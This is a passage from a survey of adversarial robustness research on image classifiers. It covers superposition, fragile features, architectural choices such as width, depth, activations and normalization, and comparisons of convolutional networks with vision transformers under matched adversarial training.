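### A bottleneck in an image classifier

Stevinson and colleagues came closer to changing superposition in real networks. They inserted a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and trained it on CIFAR-10. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the logits of the other eight classes. They compared these predictions with the effects of PGD perturbations at a budget of 2/255.

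| Dimensions before the output | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of predicted and actual effects | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Interference predicts the direction of the attack well when the layer is narrow. The setup probably explains part of this, because all ten logits depend on just two numbers when the layer has two dimensions. The same trend appeared in a ResNet-50 and in an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. It also appeared without a bottleneck when stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used.

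But interference does not predict how vulnerable these networks are. Average overlap fell fivefold from the narrowest layer to the widest, while accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points. Adversarial error grew from 46 to 75 points because clean accuracy rose so much. Accuracy on noisy and blurred images did rise with clean accuracy, so the group takes the flat accuracy under attack as evidence that reduced capacity alone doesn't explain the vulnerability. The same result counts equally against the idea that superposition among the classes causes most of the vulnerability. Interference in earlier layers, which the bottleneck doesn't directly control, may matter more.

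### Robust networks with more features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this in fully connected networks, small convolutional networks and ResNet-18s of different widths. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to each layer, calculated each dictionary feature's share p of the total activation, and defined the number of effective features as

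F = exp(−Σ p log p)

Four equally active features give F = 4, but if one feature has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

Adversarial training reduced the number of effective features in some cases and raised it in others. On tasks with two classes, the number rose to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes it tended to fall, in some layers by up to 60%. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units or filters lost features on every task, while the widest ones gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 of normal width on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, and late layers gained up to four times as many.

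By this measure, then, networks with more superposition were not always less robust. The conflict with Gorton and Lewis may be smaller than it seems. Their ResNet-18s had to distinguish ImageNet's many classes, and Bereska and colleagues also found that harder tasks shift the effect of adversarial training towards fewer features. A wide layer with spare room can also gain features without much added interference, and because the results on adversarial training are ratios, they don't show whether the features outnumbered the neurons. Bereska and colleagues warn that the counts depend on the autoencoder and are suitable only for comparisons. They relate the counts to the strength of adversarial training but don't report each network's robust accuracy.

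### Which features adversarial training drops

In August 2026, Elimadi proposed in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, leaving fewer to store. The experiments use the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Elimadi made 30 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. The network with standard training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

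The match is exact, but the experiment's design made it likely. The attack's budget was a tenth of the average size of an input, or about 1 or slightly more. A weak feature's largest possible value is around a fifth of that, so the attacker could easily erase or fake one. The sparsity levels also came from a range that Elimadi chose because adversarial training drops more features there. The mechanism is plausible for crowded networks, but it can't explain the wide networks in which Bereska and colleagues found more features after adversarial training.

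### Fragile features in the data

Elimadi's explanation is partly based on an older account of adversarial vulnerability. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by small perturbations. For inputs x with labels y of +1 or −1, they call a feature f useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive when an attacker perturbs every input to make y·f(x) as small as possible. Standard training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

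The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trained networks on images that look mislabelled. The researchers perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it as that class. An image labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to a person. New networks trained on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images when the wrong classes were random. They still reached 43.7% when every class had one fixed wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Guessing would give 10%, so the perturbations must contain patterns that help to classify real images.

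Ilyas and colleagues also built training images containing mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Standard training on these images produced networks with good robust accuracy. This is strong evidence that data affects robustness, because the training method stayed the same.

The two accounts are compatible, since one concerns which patterns a network uses and the other how it stores them. Filtering fragile features out of the data leaves fewer features to store, so the filtering experiment fits both. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the mislabelled images work because adversarial perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, found some support for a link between fragile and robust features. They trained networks on similar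 mislabelled images and tested them on images designed to contain only robust features. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 21% to 23% when the wrong labels were random and 11% to 14% when they were fixed. They conclude that many fragile features respond to small parts of larger, recognizable patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. This overlap is between patterns in the image, so it need not mean that a layer has too few dimensions.

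The accounts conflict only if each is meant to be the whole explanation. In the toy classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues, every input is real evidence for its class, yet superposition alone creates adversarial examples. Vardi and colleagues constructed a network that gives each orthogonal training point its own neuron, and it is fragile even without superposition. Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have other causes, and Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for it.

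### Predictions for width, data and number of features

For a fixed set of features, a wider layer should be more robust because it has room to separate them. But a wider network may also learn more features, so width alone doesn't determine how crowded a layer is. At a given width, networks trained on tasks with more classes or many rare features should be more fragile. An ImageNet ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 logits from 512 dimensions, while a CIFAR-10 classifier of the same width computes only ten. The theorems on feature averaging, however, imply that finer class labels make a network more robust.

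The account also predicts when two networks will share weaknesses. Rotating all of a layer's features together does not change their overlaps, so the best attack stays the same. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often the inputs for different classes were active together, which constrains how a network arranges its features. Attacks transferred between toy networks 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, 33% when they were active in pairs, and 98% when a single pattern linked all the classes. The inputs were genuine evidence in all three cases, so the fragile-features account gives little reason to expect such a difference.

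The main gap in the evidence is between toy networks and real ones. In toy networks, researchers have changed superposition directly and seen vulnerability change. In real networks, they have mostly changed robustness and then estimated superposition with autoencoders. This approach can't show that superposition caused the original vulnerability. The bottleneck experiment comes closest to a direct test, and it changed the direction of attacks much more than their success. Bereska and colleagues propose limiting superposition through a network's architecture and then measuring its robustness. That test would be convincing only if the limit applied throughout the network and left clean accuracy about the same.

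## Experiments that change width, depth, activation or normalization

The most direct way to test whether an architectural choice affects robustness is to change one part of a network and retrain it the same way. Most researchers use adversarial training, because networks with standard training have almost no accuracy under attacks of the usual size. Unless stated otherwise, the experiments described here used CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255.

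### Width and the strength of regularization

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured these two conditions separately. They defined perturbation stability as the share of images whose prediction stays the same under every allowed perturbation, even if that prediction is wrong. For example, on a dataset with ten equally common classes, a network that always predicts "cat" has perfect stability but 10% robust accuracy.

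They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that minimizes

clean loss + λ × (how much an attack changes the predicted probabilities)

The networks were 34-layer WideResNets with width factors of 1, 5 and 10. The table gives averages over three training runs, with 20-step PGD as the attack.

| Width | λ | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
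| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 5 | 9 | 82.77% | 70.66% | 55.34% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

At λ = 6, the value recommended with the original method, increasing the width from 5 to 10 lowers stability by a point. Robust accuracy drops by 0.27 points, which is less than the standard deviation between runs. The best λ rises with width, from 9 to 12 to 18, and when each network uses its best λ, the widest is the most robust.

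Wu, Chen and colleagues conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbations, but their figures support this only for a fixed λ. At about the same clean accuracy, the network of width 10 is more stable (72.04% at λ = 18) than the network of width 5 (70.66% at λ = 9). Greater width therefore seems to improve the trade-off between accuracy and stability, as long as λ is retuned.

Retuning λ helps less against attacks other than PGD. For the widest network, raising λ from 6 to 18 added 2.1 points under PGD, 1.4 under FAB and 0.4 under Square Attack.

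The group also proved that, in lazy training, the gradient of the loss is at most of order √(width × depth). They use this bound to explain why width harms stability, but a later bound by Zhu and colleagues levels off as width grows. The group did measure larger gradients in wider networks, again at a fixed λ.

Experiments with standard training agree better with the theorems that link larger networks to greater robustness. Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 128 to 2,048 neurons per layer and found that the average input margin on CIFAR-10 rose with width, in line with their theorem. On MNIST, the margin of eight-layer networks at first fell with width. Training had stopped at 99% training accuracy, which the narrow networks took up to seven epochs to reach and the widest only two. The fall disappeared once all the networks trained for equally long, so the choice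 of stopping rule can distort a comparison of widths.

Width could also harm robustness by making networks overfit. *Concave Certificates* (2026) tests this on 1,000 MNIST images, with ten runs per setting. The gap between training and test accuracy under attack did not grow sharply with width or depth.

### Capacity in the last stage

A WideResNet for CIFAR-10 processes an image in three stages, and the second and third each halve the resolution. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Huang, Wang and colleagues gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and trained all 125 combinations against PGD. Networks with about 20 million parameters differed by about 6 points in accuracy under 20-step PGD, depending on how the blocks were divided among the stages. The best network, with 9, 7 and 1 blocks, had half as many parameters as the standard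 design of 5, 5 and 5, which ranked 45th.

Removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it. Narrowing the last stage from a width factor of 10 to 4 worked about as well, giving 54.99% robust accuracy with 17 million parameters, but removing that stage entirely lowered robust accuracy by 2 points.

The group then scaled the widths of this narrowed network up and down together. Going from 1 million to 68 million parameters raised accuracy under PGD from 50.90% to 55.35%, but the final fourfold increase accounted for only 0.36 points of that gain.

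Moving capacity within a network improves robustness less when measured with AutoAttack than with PGD. With ordinary adversarial training, a reshaped network of 68 million parameters scored 2.3 points higher than a standard one of 66 million under PGD, but only 0.9 points higher under AutoAttack. Across four training methods, the AutoAttack gain ranged from 0.6 to 1.6 points. Applying the same reshaping rule to three other architectures gave gains of 0.2 to 0.8 points.

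Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) later repeated the comparison in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained both networks three times with TRADES and measured accuracies of 51.97% and 53.23% under AutoAttack, with standard deviations below 0.1. The effect is therefore real, though small. The reshaped network also needs twice as many operations per image, because the early stages work at higher resolution.

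Why should the last stage matter most? Huang, Wang and colleagues proved an upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant of a network with random Gaussian weights. It is a product over the layers, and each layer contributes

(√(width of the previous layer) + √(width of this layer)) × (standard deviation of the weights)

The bound has been read as showing that wider and deeper networks are steeper. But with the usual He starting weights, which have a standard deviation of √(2/width), each factor in the bound is 2√2 at any width, provided all layers are equally wide. The bound also treats all stages alike, whereas in the experiments the effect of reducing capacity depended on the stage. Narrowing the second stage reduced the measured steepness of the whole network without improving its stability or robust accuracy. Reducing capacity lowered steepness and increased robustness together only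 in the last stage.

The law of robustness can't explain these results either, because it depends on how many parameters a network has, not on where they are in the network. The results don't contradict the law, however.

Studies of networks with four stages support the same conclusion. *RobArch* (2023) reports that robustness improved when each stage was deeper than the one before, except for a much shallower last stage. It also warns that combining the best individual settings does not give the best network. Huang, Wang and colleagues found the same when they tried 25 combinations of their best depths and widths, none of which beat a network with only its last stage narrowed. *Robust Principles* (2023) therefore looks for a rule based on the ratio of width to depth.

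### Depth against width at a fixed cost

Huang, Lu and colleagues used TRADES to train many more networks of this kind, with 343 depth settings and 512 width settings. Neither total depth nor total width correlated substantially with robust accuracy. Networks that used the same amount of compute varied a lot in robust accuracy, and the most robust ones again had a small last stage.

They then held the number of operations constant and traded width for depth. Let D be the total number of blocks and W the sum of the three width factors. Robust accuracy rose with D/(D + W) until the ratio reached about 0.7, then fell quickly. The standard WideResNet-28-10 has 12 blocks and width factors that sum to 30, so its ratio is only 0.29. The ratio for WideResNet-70-16 is 0.41. By this measure, most robustness research uses networks that are too wide and too shallow. The 0.7 figure depends on the unit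 used for width, so it is a rule only for this family of networks.

Under Husain and Balle's theorem, deeper networks can fit data more smoothly, which is consistent with the first part of the curve. The theorem does not explain the decline beyond 0.7, which may occur because very deep, narrow networks are hard to train.

The group also changed the design of the blocks in a network of about 265 million parameters. These are averages over repeated runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.3:

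| Block design | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner attack, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Basic block of a WideResNet | 56.78% | 54.52% |
| Bottleneck block, which works on fewer channels internally | 57.49% | 55.07% |
| With parallel groups of channels | 57.50% | 55.53% |
| With groups that also feed into one another | 59.48% | 56.94% |
| With a module that reweights channels | 60.48% | 57.78% |

The reweighting module, called squeeze-and-excitation, usually improves ordinary accuracy, but its standard form lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.6 points. It helped only after the group added a connection that bypasses it.

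RobustResNet-A1 combines the new block with the new proportions and has 19 million parameters. It reached 54.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.66% for a WideResNet-28-10 that needs about the same number of operations. A WideResNet-70-16, with 267 million parameters, reached 52.80%.

### Depth under standard training

All these networks had adversarial training, which may hide how much the architecture itself contributes to robustness. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) raise this objection in *NERO-Net* and use an evolutionary search to design networks that resist attack after standard training. Their best network had 93% clean accuracy and 47% accuracy under FGSM attack.

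Accuracy under FGSM is weak evidence of robustness, because a network can easily resist a one-step attack through gradient masking. The group used FGSM for the search because they expected stronger attacks to reduce every candidate's accuracy to nearly zero, which would leave no basis for selection. After adversarial training, the evolved network reached about 40% accuracy under AutoAttack, roughly 10 points below ordinary WideResNets, though the training recipes differed.

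Experiments with standard training are more informative on easier data. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of fully connected networks that detect malicious network traffic. The networks had one to five hidden layers and were attacked with FGSM, PGD and another iterative method. The average share of successful attacks rose steadily with depth for all three attacks and at every budget. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025) had already compared five depths under FGSM, on traffic data and on MNIST.

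The layers in these networks differ in width, from 64 to 512 units, as well as in number, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth. The group explains the results by saying that deeper networks have more convoluted decision boundaries, but they did not measure the boundaries.

The trend matches the bounds of Zhu and colleagues, in which sensitivity rises with depth under He initialization. It need not conflict with the advantage that deep, narrow networks have under adversarial training, because that training penalizes the steep functions that extra depth allows.

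Attacks also became more successful as the number of input features grew from 30 to 123, as expected from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem on input dimension. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made little difference. ReLU networks resisted attack much better than networks with the smoother activations tanh and ELU. However, all three attacks rely on gradients, so gradient masking could explain part of that advantage.

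### Smooth activations

The order reverses with adversarial training on ImageNet. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) suspected in *Smooth Adversarial Training* that this jump degrades the gradients used in training. They trained ResNet-50s against a one-step attack with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and tested them against 200-step PGD.

| Activation | Accuracy under PGD |
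|---|---|
| ReLU | 33.0% |
| Softplus, a rounded ReLU, with a fairly sharp bend | 38.7% |
| SmoothReLU, which is zero for negative inputs like ReLU | 40.3% |
| SiLU, also called Swish: x ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) | 42.3% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. Most smooth activations also give nonzero outputs for negative inputs, but SmoothReLU does not, so its 7-point gain in robust accuracy came from smoothness alone.

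Another experiment kept ReLU for computing outputs but used the slope of the softplus when computing gradients during training. Accuracy rose from 33.0% to 34.5% when only the attack used this slope, to 35.8% when only the weight updates did, and to 36.9% when both did. Because the finished networks are ordinary ReLU networks, 3.9 of the 5.7 points that this softplus adds when it fully replaces ReLU come from better training. Only the remaining 1.8 require a different function at test time.

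Switching from ReLU to SiLU helped more than making the network larger. A ReLU network with three times as many layers reached 39.4%, below the 42.3% of the smaller SiLU network.

Smooth activations gave mixed results in ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with AutoAttack. Softplus and GELU beat ReLU by 2.3 and 0.7 points, but SiLU and ELU did significantly worse than ReLU. Their training errors were also 4.1 and 10.6 points higher than ReLU's, which suggests that the training recipe didn't suit them.

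Weight decay is an important part of that recipe. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) cites earlier work in which adversarial training needed more weight decay than standard training. Huang, Lu and colleagues tuned weight decay separately for each activation and found that smooth activations work well only if weight decay is not applied to the scale and shift parameters of batch normalization. With this tuning, ReLU matched or beat the smooth activations in most cases on three datasets. SiLU outperformed ReLU only with a much longer training schedule that also averaged the weights. Comparing activations at a single weight decay therefore partly measures which activation suits that setting.

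### How sharply an activation bends

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, propose that the sharpness of the bend decides how well an activation works. They used three related functions, each obtained from the one before by taking the slope and multiplying by x:

f₀(x) = ln(1 + e^(αx)) ÷ α

f₁(x) = x × f₀′(x) = x ÷ (1 + e^(−αx))

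f₂(x) = x × f₁′(x)

The first is softplus and the second is Swish. All three approach ReLU as α grows. The second derivative, which measures how quickly the slope changes, is largest at x = 0, where it equals α/4 for softplus, α/2 for Swish and α for the third function.

The group trained a ResNet-18 with each function at every whole number α from 1 to 50, so the peak second derivative went as high as 50. The three curves of AutoAttack accuracy differed when plotted against α, but nearly coincided when plotted against the peak second derivative, up to a value of about 15. Accuracy was highest when the peak second derivative was between 4 and 10. The same range was best for a WideResNet-28-10, for two other adversarial training methods, and on CIFAR-100.

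The effect is large for such a minor change. Ordinary Swish, with α = 1 and a peak of 0.5, reached 48.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Swish with a peak of 7 reached 54.79%. ReLU reached 51.37%.

Each setting had only one training run, because adversarial training takes a lot of compute. Differences between neighbouring settings are therefore weak evidence. The overall rise and fall is more convincing, since it appears across many separately trained networks.

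The proposed mechanism concerns the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Take a network with one hidden layer, output f, target y and loss ½(f − y)². For a weight that connects an input x to a hidden neuron with total input z and output weight v, the diagonal entry of the Hessian is

(v × σ′(z) × x)² + (f − y) × v × σ″(z) × x²

where σ is the activation. A larger σ″ makes the second term larger, so a sharply bent activation can make the loss more sharply curved. Xu and Zhang's work on robust overfitting also links sharp curvature in weight space to poor robustness on new data. In ResNet-18s, Yu, Su and Zhu found that the overall size of the diagonal entries was smallest when the peak second derivative was between 4 and 10.

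The match is suggestive, but the group measured it in networks with standard training, not adversarial training. The formula also explains why the Hessian would grow when the bend is too sharp, but not when it is too gentle. The group's explanation for gentle bends is that the network becomes nearly linear and loses expressive power.

That explanation can't be literally right, because networks with different values of α can represent exactly the same functions. All three activation functions satisfy f(x; α) = f(αx; 1) ÷ α, so a network can make up for any change in α by multiplying the scale and shift parameters of its batch normalization by α and dividing the weights that follow by α. α must therefore act through training, by changing where the weights start, how far each step moves them, and what weight decay penalizes. This would fit the finding of Huang, Lu and colleagues that weight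 decay on the scale and shift parameters can spoil the results of smooth activations.

The range of 4 to 10 also doesn't hold in the ImageNet experiments of Xie and colleagues. Their SiLU has a peak of 0.5 and their softplus a peak of 2.5, yet SiLU was 3.6 points better. The best sharpness probably depends on the data and the training recipe.

### Removing batch normalization

Batch normalization rescales each channel using the mean and variance of a batch of training images. At test time, it uses averages stored during training. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier groups who found that batch normalization raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness in standard training.

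Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, attribute batch normalization's extra vulnerability to the averages it stores during training. Adversarial perturbations shift the inputs to the normalization layers, so the stored averages no longer match them. The extra vulnerability disappeared when the researchers used the test batch's statistics instead, but this is impractical because each prediction then depends on the other images in the batch.

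Mixing clean and perturbed images in adversarial training reduces robustness. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports that removing the clean images improved robustness the most. Keeping separate normalization statistics for the two kinds of image also helped, as did normalizing each image on its own.

Wang and colleagues removed batch normalization and trained on an even mix of clean and perturbed ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose from 59.28% to 74.06% on clean images and from 6.23% to 9.36% under the two gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. The accuracy of a smaller ResNet-26 under the same attacks rose from 3.78% to 5.04%. Three runs of the ResNet-26 without batch normalization had a standard deviation of 0.09, so its gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

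The main benefit is to clean accuracy. Adversarial error grew from 53 to 65 points for the ResNet-50, because clean accuracy rose by much more than accuracy under attack. The new networks also standardize the weights of each layer to keep training stable, so the comparison is between two ways of controlling the scale of signals, not between controlling it and leaving it uncontrolled.

Huang, Lu and colleagues found that batch normalization gave slightly higher accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 than instance normalization, which normalizes each image separately (51.43% against 49.34%). The gap was much larger on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet (16.25% against 8.18%). They did not test networks without normalization, so these results don't contradict those of Wang and colleagues.

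### Architecture compared with chance and training

Robust accuracy usually differs little between repeated runs of the same training setup. Its standard deviation was mostly below 0.5 points in the experiments of Wu, Chen and colleagues, and mostly below 0.3 in those of Huang, Lu and colleagues. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) also reports only minor variation between runs for fully connected networks. A difference of 2 or 3 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the 0.2 points that Huang, Wang and colleagues gained by reshaping a DenseNet could easily be.

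Changes in training can move robust accuracy further than these architectural changes do. The table compares the two, using AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Seven times as many parameters (WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16) | 51.66% | 52.80% |
| Less capacity in the last stage | 51.97% | 53.23% |
| New blocks and proportions (WideResNet-28-10 to RobustResNet-A1) | 51.66% | 54.42% |
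| ReLU to Swish with a sharper bend (ResNet-18) | 51.37% | 54.79% |
| Ordinary adversarial training to TRADES (WideResNet-34-12) | 49.18% | 51.83% |
| Last epoch to best epoch (WideResNet-34-12) | 46.06% | 49.18% |
| Longer training with weight averaging and mixed images (RobustResNet-A1) | 54.42% | 59.39% |
| Longer training with 500,000 extra images (RobustResNet-A1) | 54.42% | 63.70% |

Choosing which epoch to save affects robustness more than multiplying the number of parameters by seven. One exception to this pattern is that replacing ReLU with SiLU gained 9.3 points on ImageNet. But much of the benefit of smooth activations seems to come from better gradients during training, so it is hard to say whether this is an effect of architecture.

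Better training may also reduce the advantage of a good architecture. RobustResNet-A1 beat the WideResNet-28-10 by 2.8 points with the basic recipe. With longer training, its lead over the best published network of that type was 1.9 points, and with extra data it was 0.9 points. The last two comparisons use other groups' networks, whose training recipes differed in details, so the trend is tentative.

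## Convolutional networks and transformers under matched training

Since 2021, researchers have disagreed about whether vision transformers resist adversarial perturbations better than convolutional networks. Besides architecture, the two kinds of network usually differ in size, training data, optimizer, image augmentation and activation function, and any of these can change robustness. Most of the disagreement turned out to come from these differences.

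### Filters and patches

A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image. Each output depends only on a small neighbourhood, so information from distant parts of the image comes together only after many layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, usually 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. A 224 × 224 image gives 196 tokens. Self-attention scores each token against every token, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs a weighted average over the whole image for each token.

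Either design could plausibly have been more robust. Convolution has built-in assumptions about images, such as that nearby pixels are related, so the network has less to learn from the data. That should help in adversarial training, where overfitting is severe. But small filters readily pick up edges and fine textures, which an attacker can alter with tiny changes, while attention can use the whole image from the first layer.

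### Early comparisons of public networks

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), Shao, Shi and colleagues ran AutoAttack on published ImageNet networks with standard training. They used 1,000 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one intensity level.

| Network | How it combines information across the image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | Attention over the whole image | 48.1% |
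| ViT-B/16 (larger) | Attention over the whole image | 39.8% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | Neither attention nor convolution | 34.5% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Convolution | 15.9% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | Convolution | 13.2% |
| Swin-S | Attention within small windows | 7.9% |

They concluded that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. But at a perturbation budget of 0.01, every network's accuracy was at or near 0%. Even at the smaller budget, attention doesn't explain the ranking well, because the MLP-Mixer has no attention and still beats the convolutional networks, while the Swin transformer uses attention and ranks last.

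Shao and colleagues argue that transformers rely less on fine detail than convolutional networks do. To test this, they computed PGD perturbations with a budget of 0.01 and then removed either the coarse or the fine patterns. The fine patterns alone reduced the ResNet to 3.3% accuracy but ViT-B/16 only to 33.4%, whereas the coarse patterns alone left both between 55% and 60%. This supports the argument, but filtering a finished perturbation doesn't produce the strongest attack possible with only fine or only coarse patterns.

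Differences in training were large enough to produce gaps like those in the table. Another ViT-B/16 reached 59.8% under AutoAttack, 20 points more than the one above. It was trained on ImageNet alone, using a method that looks for weights around which the loss stays low.

### Matching size and training

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies compared a ResNet-50 of about 25 million parameters with a transformer of 86 million. They instead trained a ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, on ImageNet for 100 epochs each. Clean accuracy was almost identical, at 76.9% for the ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.001, the transformer led by only 4.3 points (22.1% to 17.8%), and at 4/255 both models had 0% accuracy.

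They then trained both networks against a one-step attack with a budget of 4/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S, which uses GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

The transformer's 9-point lead over the ordinary ResNet disappeared when the ResNet used the same smooth activation function. Comparing only the transformer and the ordinary ResNet would have made the whole lead look like an effect of attention.

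The training recipes were still not identical. GELU was the only part of the transformer's recipe that helped the ResNet, although Bai and colleagues write in their abstract that convolutional networks match transformers if they "properly adopt Transformers' training recipes". The ResNet's adversarial training collapsed with AdamW, the transformer's optimizer, and became unstable with heavy augmentation. Training the transformer with the ResNet's recipe cut its accuracy under PGD from 40.3% to 31.9%.

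An identical training recipe can favour one architecture. Shao and colleagues raise this objection and prefer to compare networks whose designers tuned them separately, but that comparison also reflects how well each group tuned its network. Giving every architecture the same amount of tuning would be fairer than either approach.

Data augmentation explained another apparent advantage of the transformer. When an attacker could place textured patches over up to 10% of the image, DeiT-S with standard training kept 47.7% accuracy, while the ResNet-50 kept only 19.7%. Training the ResNet with two of the transformer's augmentations, one of which pastes pieces of one image into another, raised its accuracy to 52.4%.

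The transformer was still more accurate on images that differed from the training data. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually hard photographs, DeiT-S had 12.2% accuracy, compared with 3.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 6.3% for the ResNet-50 with the best training recipe. A ResNet-50 trained to imitate DeiT-S reached only 5.2%. The transformer also did better on noisy and blurred images. Attention may well help with such images, but handling them is a different property from adversarial robustness.

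### Making adversarial training work for transformers

Adversarial training of transformers fails easily. The first DeiT-S that Bai and colleagues trained this way had about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. Gradually strengthening the augmentation over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%.

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* that ViT-B stayed at 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, unless they capped the size of the gradients. With the cap, it reached 48.33% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. Pre-training on clean ImageNet images added about 16 points on average, and using a dataset more than ten times larger gave no further gain.

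They also weakened the attack in early epochs by ignoring some attention layers when computing the perturbation and by perturbing only some patches. This added 1 point for ViT-B but 15 for the variant ConViT-B, which trained poorly without these changes.

When Mo and colleagues compared networks of similar size, which one did better depended on the dataset. A ResNet-50 beat a small Swin transformer on CIFAR-10, by 49.0% to 44.0%, but lost by 61.0% to 71.8% on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They attribute the transformer's poor result on CIFAR-10 to the images' low resolution. Pre-training on ImageNet may also have helped the transformer on Imagenette, since ImageNet includes the same classes. The ResNet also kept its default training recipe.

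Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, changed the usual transformer training recipe one step at a time. They used XCiT-S12, a transformer with a modified form of attention, on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Recipe | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 28.70% |
| Plus a budget that grows over the first 10 epochs | 29.36% |
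| Plus weak augmentation instead of heavy | 38.78% |
| Plus ten times more weight decay | 41.78% |

The same recipe also helped ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows several design features from transformers. With the usual recipe, its training collapsed and its accuracy was 0.08%, which shows that adversarial training can be fragile in networks without attention too. With the new recipe, ConvNeXt-T reached 44.44%, the highest accuracy of the networks trained this way, compared with 37.90% for DeiT-S.

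### A theory of attention under attack

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analyse how the perturbation budget affects what attention learns. In their model, each input has M patches. One patch is a signal vector, μ₊ or μ₋ depending on the label, and the others are random noise. The two signal vectors are at right angles and have the same length, ‖μ‖. The attacker can move every patch by an ℓ2 distance of up to τ. The network is a single attention layer with a fixed linear readout:

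f(X) = average over patches xₗ of softmax(xₗᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ) X W_V w_O

The matrices W_Q and W_K determine how much weight each patch gets, and W_V determines what information the patch contributes. Adversarial training changes only these three matrices.

The result depends on the number of training examples, N, and on the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ‖μ‖ ÷ (σ√d), where d is the dimension of a patch and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In the table, h is the width of the attention layer:

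| | Small budget | Moderate budget |
|---|---|---|
| Size of τ | At most of order ‖μ‖/log h | Larger, up to order ‖μ‖ |
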